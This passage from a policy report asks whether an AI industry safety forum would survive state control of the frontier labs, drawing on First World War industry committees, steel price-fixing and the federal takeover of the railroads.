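Or the government might take over only the three leading labs. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could then keep the Forum going, recruit some smaller developers, and publish a scathing letter about safety in the state program. The Forum would still exist, and its members would talk freely even when that annoyed the government. But it would learn nothing about the most capable models, so it couldn't warn anyone about them.

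Finally, the Forum's staff might move to CAISI and run a desk that passes warnings from lab to lab. The Forum's work would continue, but it would no longer be independent. The labs' candor would depend on whether they trusted the desk to keep what they told it from regulators elsewhere in the government.

Candor is the hardest of the four to observe, since the Forum doesn't publish how many items its members exchange. Independence is probably the easiest to lose. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the tax category for business leagues. It is funded by member fees, does no lobbying and answers to a board of company representatives, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The annual report lists six directors, one from each member, and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 fiscal year. A government that controlled a lab would control its director and its fee. If the board decides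 by majority, control of four labs would be enough to silence the Forum without closing it.

### The argument in four steps

The case that the Forum would end goes like this:

1. The Forum exists to let separate rivals cooperate.
2. State control ends their separateness.
3. The state can do the Forum's work itself.
4. The state will not let its labs do that work outside government.

The Forum would therefore have no role.

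Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't show that the Forum's work would end. If the state can do that work and chooses to, the Forum would fail the existence test but pass the function test, both because the state had taken over its work. The argument also leaves open whether candor and independence would survive, and a government office would find those hardest to reproduce.

Nobody seems to have argued in print about whether nationalizing the labs would end the Forum. Writers on nationalization mostly focus on who should own the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take a "weapon of mass destruction" out of the hands of oligarchs. Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into national labs under democratic control if investors gave up on them.

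The closest thing to a view on the Forum is a proposal whose seven safety features do not include an industry body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, into one project under its direct control. The features include rules for pausing, a board with binding authority and an internal audit. The omission fits the argument that the Forum would end, but it is weak evidence because a design for a single project already assumes there are no rival labs.

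### Does the Forum need rivals?

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the best support for the first step. Commercial pressure pushes the labs toward a race to the bottom on safety. Joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the danger, but the labs may hold back for fear of antitrust scrutiny, even when cooperation would plainly do good. A body with lawyers and a narrow agreement is a sensible response to that fear, and much of the Forum's machinery would make no sense if the fear didn't exist. Colleagues in one organization can tell each other about a jailbreak without first needing a list of nine permitted uses.

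Other parts of the Forum's work have little to do with rivalry. Its mandate extends beyond companies to academia and civil society. Philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside the four founding companies. One of the fund's grants paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test, not just the labs, and they could still use it if only one lab were left.

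Companies that the government left alone would also still need somewhere to talk, and they could still qualify as frontier developers. Under the Forum's definition, a frontier model must outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can qualify. If the state kept its own models inside a secure facility, they would never count as widely deployed and would not raise the standard that other models must meet. The Forum could therefore continue with members that met its definition, even if the most capable models were held by the state and its members knew little about them.

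The first step is therefore right about the sharing agreement and mostly wrong about the grants. Refuting it altogether would require an example of a safety body that stayed useful to members who didn't compete with each other. Relevant evidence appears under "Safety bodies with state-owned members".

### Ownership is not merger

The best reason to expect a merger is that the motives for a takeover are also motives for combining the labs. Hadshar and Davidson, the Forethought researchers who argued against a single project, accept that pooling all Western computing power would, other things equal, speed up development. They also accept that a single project would give spies fewer targets. They doubt either advantage would hold up in practice, but a government that had seized the labs to stay ahead of China or to stop theft would presumably find these advantages convincing.

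A merger would also remove many of the differences that the Forum exists to reconcile. Hastings-Woodhouse compares how much "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had to grow before each lab's safety framework required new tests. OpenAI's threshold was a doubling, Anthropic's a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Three companies need meetings and a brief to settle on a common figure, while the director of a single project can choose one alone.

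The objection is that governments can control companies without combining them, and usually have reasons to keep them separate. In *Soft Nationalization*, researchers at Convergence Analysis call a government consolidation of frontier AI legally, politically and practically unlikely. They expect Washington to introduce controls one at a time instead, such as vetting staff, classifying research or limiting deployment. One reason they give is that the AI units of Microsoft, Google and Meta are too closely tied to the rest of each business to separate easily.

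The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts a similar escalation. The government first demands to see what the labs are doing, then requires its permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the labs into classified work. It considers seizing them outright only if these steps fall short or a crisis hits. The likely result resembles the defense industry, with private owners, staff with security clearances and heavy dependence on the state. Defense contractors keep secrets from each other even though they share a customer, so labs in that position would still have a use for the Forum.

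One reply posted under *Soft Nationalization* fairly objects that if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence, it would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Predictions based on cost and inconvenience are a weak guide to what a government would do if it thought national survival was at stake.

So the second step holds for a full merger but fails for most milder forms of control. Even a merger might leave some rivalry, since Hadshar and Davidson expect teams inside a single project to race each other. But those teams would share a boss who could settle their disputes. The section "Whether a safety body has a role once rival labs merge" discusses the merger case.

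An industry in which one government controlled several companies for years, and they still had secrets worth trading, would refute this step. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac come close to being such a case, at least until 2025. The section "American railroad associations under federal control, 1917–1920" covers the opposite extreme, a single operator for a whole industry.

### Could the state do the work?

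On paper, the project in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would have powers that the Forum lacks. Technical teams must report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. Staff who disagree with a safety decision can use a dissent channel, where a surrogate argues for them so that they stay anonymous.

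The model for emergencies is CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The Forum can only invite its members to share information. Spending the Forum's entire annual revenue of $3 million on a replacement would be a negligible expense for a government.

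Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations describe people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource, and the private sector increasingly employs them. No institution, public or private, has yet done such testing at scale. This shortage is a good objection when the government controls the labs from outside, but a weaker one after a complete takeover, because the government would acquire the experts along with the companies.

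A lab under state control might not keep its safety researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, drawing on a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing a company to remove the refusals from its model. In this scenario, the first to leave are three or four senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. They have the strongest convictions and enough money to quit. Those who stay write memos to protect themselves, communication becomes slower and more formal, and security clearances separate colleagues who used to talk to each other.

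This is a thought experiment with invented details, and a government that spent heavily and provoked fewer disputes might do better. Still, it illustrates a weakness of the state as a replacement. Coercion would drive out safety researchers early and make the remaining staff less frank. The state could order people to report a listed capability, but it couldn't order them to mention an odd result they weren't sure about.

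This step in the argument would be in doubt if a government had taken control of an industry and then ended up handing the technical work back to the industry's own committees. "War Industries Board sections and war service committees, 1917–1919" covers the American experience.

### Would the state let its labs talk?

Secrecy is the strongest reason to think the Forum would not survive state control. Its category of "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or skill at hacking, is more or less a list of what an intelligence service would want to classify. The Council on Foreign Relations writers warn that national-security designations "expand when left undefined". Some procedures for handling models in secret already exist. An article in The Cairo Review describes an executive order of June 2026 that lets labs volunteer a model to the government 30 days before release,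 for testing under classified conditions.

The same article describes a dispute that ought to worry the Forum more. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. According to public reporting, the warning came from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify the restriction.

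Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and jailbreaks are a clear example of what its agreement covers. Whatever the two companies told each other, a report to Washington led to restrictions on a member's product. Even without nationalization, a lab that saw this happen has a reason to be careful about which rivals learn of its next jailbreak.

But a government with its own labs would still need to warn everyone else. A trick that defeats the state's model may well defeat the commercial models that banks and hospitals use, and keeping it secret would leave those banks and hospitals exposed. The Council on Foreign Relations piece proposes three levels of disclosure for a testing body: unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the lab, and classified details of capabilities. In March 2025 the Forum sorted biology test results in a similar way, into those for the public, those for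 trusted experts and those to keep private. A state lab could take part in a scheme like that without revealing its most dangerous findings.

It might have trouble getting in, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a firm to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support third-party evaluations, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The firm must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. A lab in conservatorship could meet these criteria if the conservator agreed, but a secret program could not publish its guidelines. The remaining members would then have to decide whether to relax the publication rule for a government that might also be regulating them.

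The section "Competition law, ethics rules and secrecy after a takeover" covers whether the law would allow such an arrangement. The historical question is whether governments have ever tolerated one. If even one state-owned operator kept telling private or foreign peers about its own failures, with its government's knowledge, the fourth step would not be a general rule.

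## War Industries Board sections and war service committees, 1917–1919

During the First World War, the American government took charge of most of the country's manufacturing and found that it couldn't manage without the manufacturers' own committees. The War Industries Board, a federal agency, decided which factories got scarce materials and negotiated the prices of those materials. By the armistice of November 1918, about 400 committees of businessmen were supplying the board with figures, advising on its decisions and sometimes carrying them out.

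The Board directed steel mills, tire factories and tanneries but held no shares in them. Shareholders kept their property, managers kept their jobs, and the companies went on selling at a profit, often a very good one. Of the six forms of state control, this arrangement is closest to an order under the Defense Production Act. The next section covers the railroads, which the government did take over.

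The case is therefore evidence only about what happens to industry bodies when a state directs private companies. A body that survived state direction might not survive if the state bought or seized its members. But the argument that the Forum would end relies partly on the claim that the state can do the Forum's work itself. That depends mostly on what officials know and whom they can hire, and the Board's experience is directly relevant to both.

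### Businessmen who advised the Army on what to buy

In 1916 Congress set up the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries, to plan for war production. Seven outsiders advised it, among them the financier Bernard Baruch, the union leader Samuel Gompers and Julius Rosenwald of Sears, Roebuck. According to the War Department's *A Handbook of Economic Agencies of the War of 1917* (1919), the seven seem to have done nothing until the United States broke off relations with Germany. On February 13, 1917, they decided to form committees from the main industries. After the United States declared war in April, the number of committees grew to more than 150.

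The committee members were prominent men in the trades they advised on, and they worked without pay. They told the government what factories could make, helped speed up deliveries, negotiated prices and shared out contracts. The Council asked the National Boot and Shoe Manufacturers Association to appoint the shoe committee, which arranged maximum prices for hides with the meatpackers. Shoe manufacturers received the Army's specifications and bid for the contracts.

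Koistinen (1967), in *The “Industrial-Military Complex” in Historical Perspective*, found that businessmen in temporary government service planned and ran much of the mobilization because few federal employees understood the economy or had managed anything large.

The obvious objection to the committees was that a shoe manufacturer advising the Army on shoes might advise it to buy his own. Congress debated the committees at length in the summer of 1917, and a Senate committee later investigated alleged conflicts of interest, particularly in the group that handled supplies. Many members of Congress thought the experts had settled in Washington to push up prices at public expense, according to Ami Abou-bakr (2013). That suspicion also made President Wilson reluctant to support the arrangement openly.

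Congress addressed conflicts of interest in the Lever Act of August 10, 1917, which gave the government control over food and fuel. The Act barred anyone who acted for the United States, even as an unpaid adviser, from trying to get the government to place a contract in which he or his company had a financial interest. He also could not take part in recommending such a contract without disclosing his interest in writing.

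This came close to banning committees made up of manufacturers. Many members resigned, and on December 7, 1917, the Council announced it was dissolving the committees.

### The committees move to the Chamber of Commerce

Walter Gifford, the Council's director, came up with the plan for replacing them. *Bernard Baruch* (Cuff, 1969) describes his disagreement with Baruch, which had started months earlier. Gifford wanted every industry to have a recognized body to represent it in an orderly way, while Baruch, who had made his money in speculative investment, preferred to telephone a few people he trusted. Gifford's system was too slow for the spring of 1917, but once the conflict-of-interest dispute had discredited the informal method, he took his plan to the United States Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber, which had wanted an official part in the war effort for some time, accepted eagerly.

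Under the new arrangement, each industry would have a war service committee belonging to the industry, not the government. An official would make the decision, and the committee's members could argue openly for their trade because they no longer claimed to be advising on the public's behalf.

The new committees often had the same members as the old ones. In April 1917 the American Institute of Accountants appointed a committee under E. L. Suffern to advise the Council. When the Council dissolved it, the institute kept it going as a war service committee with the same chairman, members and duties. The War Department concluded that the reorganization had brought "only a nominal change in relations", since the old committees reappeared either inside the War Industries Board or as war service committees.

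A manufacturer on one of the earlier committees could help distribute the government's contracts. On a war service committee, he could recommend and complain, but formally an official had to sign, though that official had often come from the same industry.

Trade associations organized some of the committees, and the Board's own sections organized others. The National Association of Stationers and Manufacturers created the one for stationery, and the Dry Saturating Felt Manufacturers' Association organized the one for roofing felt. But the Board's Brass Section organized the committee for safety razors, and its Hardware and Hand Tool Section organized the one for spring knitting needles. In those two cases, a government office created the body that was supposed to represent an industry to it, presumably because it needed a representative to deal with.

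The committee members were not government employees, so their companies or trade associations presumably paid for their work, as the Forum's members do when they lend experts to a working group.

### Baruch's Board and its commodity sections

The War Industries Board began on July 28, 1917, as an advisory group under the Council. It had no formal authority over any civilian or military office, and the Army and Navy continued to place orders independently. Its first chairman, Frank Scott, resigned in October. The second, the railroad president Daniel Willard, resigned in January 1918, complaining that the Board lacked power. By that winter, supply had begun to break down, and senators were pressing for a powerful munitions department.

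On March 4, 1918, Wilson asked Baruch to take over as chairman and gave him the final say on everything except prices. The Board would open up new supplies, convert factories, conserve materials, decide whose orders came first, advise on prices and buy for the Allies. On May 28 Wilson made it independent of the Council.

Baruch ran the War Industries Board through commodity sections, small offices that each dealt with one material or group of products. Businessmen on temporary government service staffed them for a dollar a year or nothing. The War Department's list includes sections for acids and heavy chemicals, brass, felt, pulp and paper, rubber, hardware and hand tools, and sole and belting leather. There were fewer sections than war service committees because one section often dealt with several trades. The Pulp and Paper Section, for instance, worked with the makers of roofing felt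 and rope-paper sacks. The section chiefs met every week.

A section could help a manufacturer get materials or keep him from getting them. The Board ranked orders by urgency, and a company that refused to cooperate could be put last in line for steel or coal. In May 1918 the sole leather section got tanners and shoe manufacturers to agree that civilians would get only the leather that wasn't good enough for government shoes. Its staff visited tanneries to check that they were producing the right kind of leather.

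In practice, the section and the war service committee did much of this together. Koistinen's *Planning War, Pursuing Peace* notes that the committees existed only to advise, but that sections and committees "usually operated as one". In the rubber industry, for example, the old rubber committee became the Rubber Industry War Service Committee on December 18, 1917. It soon had divisions for tires, boots, gas masks and a dozen other products, run by executives such as Harvey Firestone. The Board didn't set up a Rubber Section until August 5, 1918, when the industry had already been organizing itself for more than seven months.

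The rubber committee reduced the number of tire sizes from 287 to nine, cut water bottles from 455 styles and sizes to four, and eliminated about 5,500 styles of footwear. Its members knew which tires the country could do without, and officials in Washington probably didn't. Because the committee represented the main producers, each producer could drop a size without worrying that a competitor would keep selling it.

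The Rubber Association of America, a private trade association founded in 1900, became the official recipient of the country's crude rubber imports on April 13, 1918. The government had first call on all of them, and the association decided how much of the rest each competing manufacturer received. Its power to do this came from the government rather than from its members' agreement to obey it.

Information also went from the government to the companies. The importers of hides and skins had a committee to deal with the government "in a confidential way". It published no minutes, but in 1918 it sent its members 109 bulletins explaining official rulings. This service was useful but did not require much independence, and the committee would probably not have received advance notice of further rulings if it had denounced one.

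The number of companies matters for any comparison with the frontier labs. The wartime government needed committees partly because it couldn't talk to thousands of manufacturers individually. Only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. A government that directed only a handful of labs could telephone each of them, as Baruch would have liked to do with manufacturers, and would have less need of a body to represent them.

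### How the Board and the steelmakers set prices

In steel, the industry ended up doing much of the work even though the government was determined to intervene. United States Steel, Bethlehem and Midvale made close to two-thirds of the country's steel. Elbert Gary, the head of United States Steel, in effect spoke for the industry throughout the war.

After the declaration of war, steel prices rose sharply. *Government Control over Prices* (Garrett, Lubin and Stewart, 1920), an official history, gives the price of basic pig iron as $32.25 a ton in March 1917 and $52.50 in July. Government purchasing offices had trouble getting steel at all.

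Cuff and Urofsky (1970), in *The Steel Industry and Price-Fixing During World War I*, call what followed a "pragmatic accommodation". Officials considered tougher measures. In May 1917 Wilson talked about naming fair prices and requiring any company that rejected them to do so in writing, so that he could appeal to the public. Secretary of War Newton Baker told him that neither Congress nor the American people would accept outright federal control of steel. The Federal Trade Commission spent the summer investigating the companies' costs.

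On September 24, 1917, Wilson approved prices that the steelmakers had accepted in a *Steel Prices Cut in Half by New Scale* deal, as one newspaper headline summed it up. The Allies and the American public would pay the same as the government, the mills would run at full capacity, and the companies would not cut wages. The Board gave these figures for the reductions:

| Product | Earlier price | Agreed price |
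|---|---|---|
| Coke, per net ton | $16.00 | $6.00 |
| Pig iron, per gross ton | $58.00 | $33.00 |
| Steel bars, per hundredweight | $5.50 | $2.90 |
| Structural shapes, per hundredweight | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Steel plates, per hundredweight | $11.00 | $3.25 |

The reductions looked better than they were. The trade paper *Iron Age* pointed out that pig iron had recently been selling for $50 or less, not $58. The following year, the economist Abraham Berglund judged that the new prices were far below the latest quotations but not low, even allowing for wartime costs.

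The agreement covered only basic materials. The Board fixed prices for half-finished steel on October 11 and for some finished products on November 5, but thousands of sizes, grades and shapes still had no fixed prices. On November 5 Wilson asked the industry itself to bring the remaining prices into line.

The American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, had its committee on steel do the work that war service committees did in other trades. The committee issued schedules of maximum prices on November 13, November 20, December 22 and January 7. They covered products from horseshoes to locomotive castings and had the same standing as the Board's own prices. The committee told members that it relied on their "patriotism and good faith" to adjust any price it had missed. Garrett and colleagues found that the government had largely left the institute to both write and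 enforce the schedules.

The steel industry's trade association was now telling its members what to charge at the president's request, which would have invited prosecution in peacetime. The government had decided that steel should be cheaper, but only steelmakers knew how the price of a boiler tube ought to relate to the price of a steel plate. Cuff and Urofsky add that most companies had followed United States Steel's prices for years and shared a common method of calculating freight charges. The government could therefore take over a pricing system that the companies had already built.

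The steelmakers did not get everything they asked for. From March 1918 a Price Fixing Committee under the businessman Robert Brookings reviewed their prices every three months. It included officials from the Federal Trade Commission and the Fuel Administration and representatives of labor, agriculture, the Army and the Navy. At the meeting of March 20, the steelmakers presented figures showing rapidly rising costs and asked for prices that would last six months. The committee disregarded the figures because it considered the winter abnormal, refused to set prices for more than three months, and cut the price of pig iron by a dollar a ton.

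The official index of iron and steel prices stood 270 percent above its prewar level in July 1917. By November it had fallen to 118 percent above, where it stayed until the armistice. Some of the fall came before September, while buyers and sellers were expecting controls. United States Steel still made more than half a billion dollars after tax during the war years and earned over 15 percent on its investment, although officials had proposed a limit of 12 percent. Bethlehem and the other companies averaged 24 percent.

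The steelmakers also knew what might happen if they refused. Years later, Gary told the institute's annual dinner that the government had considered taking over the industry in the fall of 1917 or the spring of 1918, until he and others protested. Time reported that he traced the idea to the secretary of the treasury, William McAdoo. Gary's account needs some caution because he was a leading figure in the story. But the Board did use this kind of threat. In August 1917 it resolved to seize the copper the Allies needed if producers wouldn't sell it on the Board's terms. Producers had asked for 25 cents a pound, and the Board had countered with 20. The producers delivered 77 million pounds with the price to be settled later, and in September the government fixed it at 23.5 cents.

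If Washington directed the labs without buying them, it would most likely follow this pattern of threat, negotiation and delegation. The Defense Department threatened Anthropic in February 2026, but it has not yet had to ask the industry to work out the technical details of anything it compelled. If it did, officials would want to borrow a document like the Forum's severity scale for jailbreaks, for the same reason that Wilson's officials needed the institute's price schedules.

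### Closure, and the return of antitrust law

The Board closed less than two months after the armistice of November 11, 1918. On November 13, a committee from the steel institute met with the institute's members to discuss how to keep the industry stable. Baruch disagreed and resigned, which Wilson accepted on November 30. The Rubber Section closed on December 21, the sections for acids and sole leather on December 31, and the Board itself on January 1, 1919.

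Some officials and business leaders wanted to continue the cooperation. In early 1919 the Commerce Department created an Industrial Board under George Peek, who had worked for Baruch, to get industries to agree on lower prices so that customers would start buying again. In the first big test, steel producers agreed on a price schedule, but the government's own Railroad Administration, one of the largest buyers of steel, refused to pay it. The attorney general thought such agreements were illegal. Benjamin Beede explains in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that the Industrial Board did not survive its conflict with the antitrust laws.

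The companies and some of the people were the same as in 1918, but the war had ended, and with it the government's willingness to overlook antitrust law. For the Forum, this precedent is more worrying than the closure of the commodity sections. A body that relied on the state's permission to do things the law normally forbids would have to stop doing them when the permission ended, even if its members wanted to carry on.

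Many of the industry committees had grown out of trade associations, which they could return to after the war. The Rubber Association, for example, was older than the war. The acids committee began as a group advising the Council and joined the Chemical Alliance, an industry organization, in November 1917. After the war the alliance kept it as a section and assigned it to guide manufacturers through the return to peace. The War Department published its handbook in September 1919, too early to show how many other committees lasted, but trade associations became more active in the 1920s.

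Many of them wanted to go on exchanging figures about their business, and the Supreme Court soon gave them a reason to be careful. *American Column and Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) concerned a hardwood manufacturers' association and its "Open Competition Plan", whose 365 member companies produced about a third of the country's hardwood. Each company sent the association daily sales reports with copies of the invoices, along with its price lists and figures on its shipments, stocks and monthly output. The association sent the results back to the members. It also held frequent meetings, where its manager of statistics warned members against producing too much.

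Although nobody had signed an agreement on prices, the Court held by six votes to three that the plan was an unlawful combination to restrict output and raise prices. Justice John Clarke, writing for the majority, thought that genuine competitors would not give their rivals such a detailed daily account of their business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He argued that the small, scattered mills needed reliable information to compete sensibly, and warned that they might merge if they couldn't share it.

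Brandeis warned that banning information sharing could push firms to merge, whereas here a merger might end the sharing. The ruling he dissented from was narrower than it first appeared. In 1925 the Court allowed a group of flooring manufacturers to circulate average costs and figures on past sales, which they also made public. Whether sharing was legal depended on the kind of information and what members were likely to do with it.

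The hardwood plan had nothing like the Forum's list of nine permitted uses. A member that learned a rival's stocks and prices could use them in its own sales strategy, and the association encouraged it to. In 1921 the government was prosecuting the hardwood companies, only three years after it had encouraged whole industries to share information. The section on competition law considers whether modern antitrust law would accept the Forum's list if the government ran some of the members.

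The wartime model returned in 1933, when the National Recovery Administration tried to revive the economy through similar cooperation between government and business. Its head, Hugh Johnson, had been the Army's representative on the War Industries Board. The agency lasted until 1935.

### Who was in charge

People with a stake in the Board's reputation wrote the first accounts of it. Baruch published his report, *American Industry in the War*, in 1921. Two years later, Grosvenor Clarkson's *Industrial America in the World War* portrayed the Board as a kind of industrial dictatorship, headed by Baruch, to which business had consented. On this view, the state had absorbed industry, at least during the war.

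Baruch had commissioned Clarkson's book, as Cuff found from their correspondence. Scott, the Board's forgotten first chairman, resented it. He and his allies, including Baker and Gifford, arranged for Thomas Frothingham to write a competing history, which appeared in 1927. They reviewed the text, and Frothingham reproduced parts of their letters almost word for word. Clarkson's version prevailed, however, and American textbooks of the 1960s were still describing Baruch as an economic dictator.

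Cuff thought this was largely a myth. He argued that Baruch was good at finding capable people and representing the Board in public, while his subordinates, who understood their industries, made most of the detailed decisions. He compared Baruch with the officials who ran rationing in the Second World War, who gave few orders because they didn't know what to order. Cuff's 1973 book on the Board remains the main scholarly account, according to his obituary. Beede agrees that the Board relied largely on voluntary cooperation and had to negotiate with large industries such as steel and motor vehicles.

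If Baruch wasn't really in command, industry may have been. Murray Rothbard took an extreme form of this view in *The Progressive Era*, arguing that big business had been enthusiastic about wartime planning and that the Chamber of Commerce had long wanted cartels with federal protection. An Independent Institute essay makes a similar case based on how the sections were staffed. Baruch and his appointees knew little about most of the industries they were supposed to direct, so they hired people from those industries and had committees of executives oversee them.

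Koistinen's account is less conspiratorial. He describes the Board as a partnership that inseparably mixed public and private interests. He considers it an effective, if crude, way of preparing the economy for war, and blames the War Department more than business for the Board's failures.

The evidence from steel fits a bargain between government and industry better than a takeover of either by the other. The Price Fixing Committee turned down Gary's colleagues in March 1918, which is hard to explain if industry had captured the state. The state also needed the institute to set thousands of prices, and the companies made a lot of money, neither of which would have been true if the state had absorbed industry. The government could cut off a company's materials, but it depended on the company to tell it what the materials were for.

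That dependence hardly diminished. The businessmen took their knowledge with them when they went home, and Robert Lewis's *Calculating Property Relations* (2016) notes that when the war ended, the federal government still knew little about the country's industrial capacity beyond a basic list of factories and their locations.

This is evidence against the claim that a state controlling the labs could do the Forum's work itself, especially where control is partial, as it was in 1918. A government that only issued orders to the labs would have to keep consulting them, and would probably find it convenient to consult them together.

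### Tires, brass and safety

The committees exchanged information about production and very little about safety. The War Department's handbook lists only two war service committees under "Safety", one for makers of safety pins and one for makers of safety razors, and both worked on saving metal.

Worker safety was mostly the job of government offices. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, the government's shipbuilding company, put a safety engineer in every shipbuilding district to inspect plants and promote better practice. The Army's Ordnance Department studied conditions in munitions plants and recommended standards. The Labor Department worked on mechanical safety standards with the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, which now houses CAISI. This is some evidence that a state can handle safety without an industry body. However, an inspector walking through a plant can see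 an unguarded machine but not a flaw in an AI model's safeguards, and the people most likely to know about such a flaw would be at the lab.

Some of the committees' technical work was closer to the Forum's. A group from the rubber industry wrote specifications for all the rubber goods that the Army used and checked them with the Bureau of Standards. This work on common practices went smoothly under state direction, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's work on data standards did nearly a century later. It ended in January 1919 because the Army had stopped buying, not because the companies disagreed.

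A steelmaker also had good reasons to tell its trade association, and through it the government, how much steel it could make. The government was going to buy the steel, and an honest figure might bring more orders and the coal to fill them. A lab that reports a failure in its own safeguards can expect no such reward, and the wartime committees never had to ask their members for that kind of disclosure. The lab may someday get a warning from a competitor in return, but in the meantime it has admitted a weakness to its rivals and perhaps to an official who can restrict its product.

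## American railroad associations under federal control, 1917–1920

At noon on December 28, 1917, the federal government took possession of the country's main railroads, which had competed with each other until then, and ran them as one system until March 1, 1920. American steam railroads had about 397,000 miles of track at the end of 1916, according to the *Report of the Director General of Railroads* (1918). Steelmakers and tire companies, by contrast, ran their own businesses throughout the war, though the War Industries Board gave them instructions.

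The Army's 1916 appropriation let the president take over transportation in wartime, so President Wilson had legal authority to seize the railroads, whereas Truman had none when he seized the steel mills in 1952. This makes the railroads the closest American parallel to a government that seizes rival labs and combines their work. The industry body that had been coordinating the railroads lasted three days under federal control, but most of the bodies that wrote technical rules survived it.

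### The Railroads' War Board

The larger railroads belonged to the American Railway Association, a private body for discussing and recommending ways to run a railroad. Members had to operate at least 100 miles of line and had one vote for every thousand miles.

On April 11, 1917, five days after the United States declared war on Germany, the railroads' chief executives met in Washington and resolved to run their lines as a single continental system until the war ended. They put five of their number in charge, with Fairfax Harrison as chairman. The group's official name was the Executive Committee of the association's Special Committee on National Defense, but people called it the Railroads' War Board. Two more members represented the Council of National Defense and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads. Subcommittees dealt with freight cars,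 equipment standards, military fares and accounting.

The Board could give orders only because about 693 railroads had each ratified the resolution. The Forum's information-sharing agreement depends on its members' consent in much the same way.

The War Department credited the Board with more unity and efficiency than American railroads had ever achieved, but Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation*, judged the results "not satisfactory". Both may be right, because the railroads could have been running better than ever and still not well enough for the traffic of 1917. According to *The Great Railroad War*, a book review in Railway Age, shipments with priority tags made up as much as 85 percent of the freight in some regions. Nobody had coordinated the trains with the ships' sailing schedules, and loaded freight cars ended up being used as warehouses.

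The obvious remedy was to pool the railroads' equipment and send freight by whichever line had room. On November 24, after talks with federal officials, the Board told the railroads east of Chicago to pool all available facilities as far as necessary. They could share tracks, engines and cars, but competing railroads could not legally share their earnings. The Board asked the attorney general to promise not to prosecute railroads for pooling, but he refused and said he would uphold the law as long as it was on the books.

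The Board therefore could not compensate a railroad that lost money by following its orders. If the Board moved a company's freight to a rival's line, the rival kept the revenue. Wilson gave this as a main reason for the takeover. In his statement, which appears in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), he praised the executives' patriotism and ability, but said that several railroads had already suffered by cooperating and should not have to suffer further.

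The ICC had told Congress in early December that voluntary action could never do enough. According to Financial History (2024), the ICC offered two choices: take possession of the railroads, or suspend most of the antitrust laws so that they could operate as one organization. Wilson took possession, though suspending the laws might have saved the War Board.

The Board stopped work when federal control began on December 28, and the new director general of railroads, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, authorized its formal dissolution on December 31. Parts of it moved into the government. McAdoo's accounting committee, for example, took over the Board's subcommittees on military transportation accounting almost intact, and their accountants in the field continued their work as before.

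The War Board is good evidence for the argument that the Forum would end under state control. The Board's job was to get separate companies to act together, and once McAdoo could order them to, it was no longer needed. But it had been struggling for months before the government stepped in, and its task was harder than the Forum's. The Board asked its members to give up revenue, whereas the Forum mostly asks for information. If the Forum ever asked one lab to delay a profitable model for everybody's safety, it would face the same problem as the Board, because it couldn't compensate the lab for the loss either.

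### What the government took over

McAdoo's first general order let railroad officers and employees stay in their jobs, on the same terms and under the same bosses. From then on, the railroads had to use terminals and locomotives for the national system, no matter who owned them, and could ignore a shipper's choice of route if another was faster. In January 1918 McAdoo put the presidents of the New York Central, the Illinois Central and the Chicago & North Western in charge of three regions. The regional directors and the managers of individual lines later had to cut their ties with the railroad corporations and answer only to him.

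The railroad corporations remained private companies during and after the takeover. Under the Federal Control Act of March 21, 1918, the government could guarantee each one a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. Anything the railroads earned above that belonged to the government. The corporations also kept their boards and stockholders. In the Lehigh Valley Railroad's *Sixty-Sixth Report* (1920), the directors reported to stockholders on a year in which the government had run their railroad. The Act required federal control to end within 21 months after the conclusion of peace.

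For the industry's associations, the important order was General Order No. 6, of January 28, 1918. McAdoo prohibited the railroads from spending operating revenue on:

- agents or anyone else hired to influence legislation
- lawyers who weren't doing necessary legal work for the company
- associations of railroads, unless he had approved the association in advance
- elections or any other political purpose

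The first and last of these resemble what the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did 90 years later, when he stopped their lobbying in the first weeks. McAdoo's ban covered only operating revenue, so a company could presumably still lobby with the money the government paid it. The third item let McAdoo stop the railroads from paying dues to any association he disliked, so he didn't have to close an association that depended on those dues.

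### The Bureau of Explosives

The Bureau of Explosives, the railroads' own inspectorate for dangerous freight, was one of the associations that needed his approval. The industry formed it in 1907 as what the Association of American Railroads' *AAR Bureau of Explosives (BOE)* calls a "self-policing agency", and it developed the first safety rules for hazardous materials.

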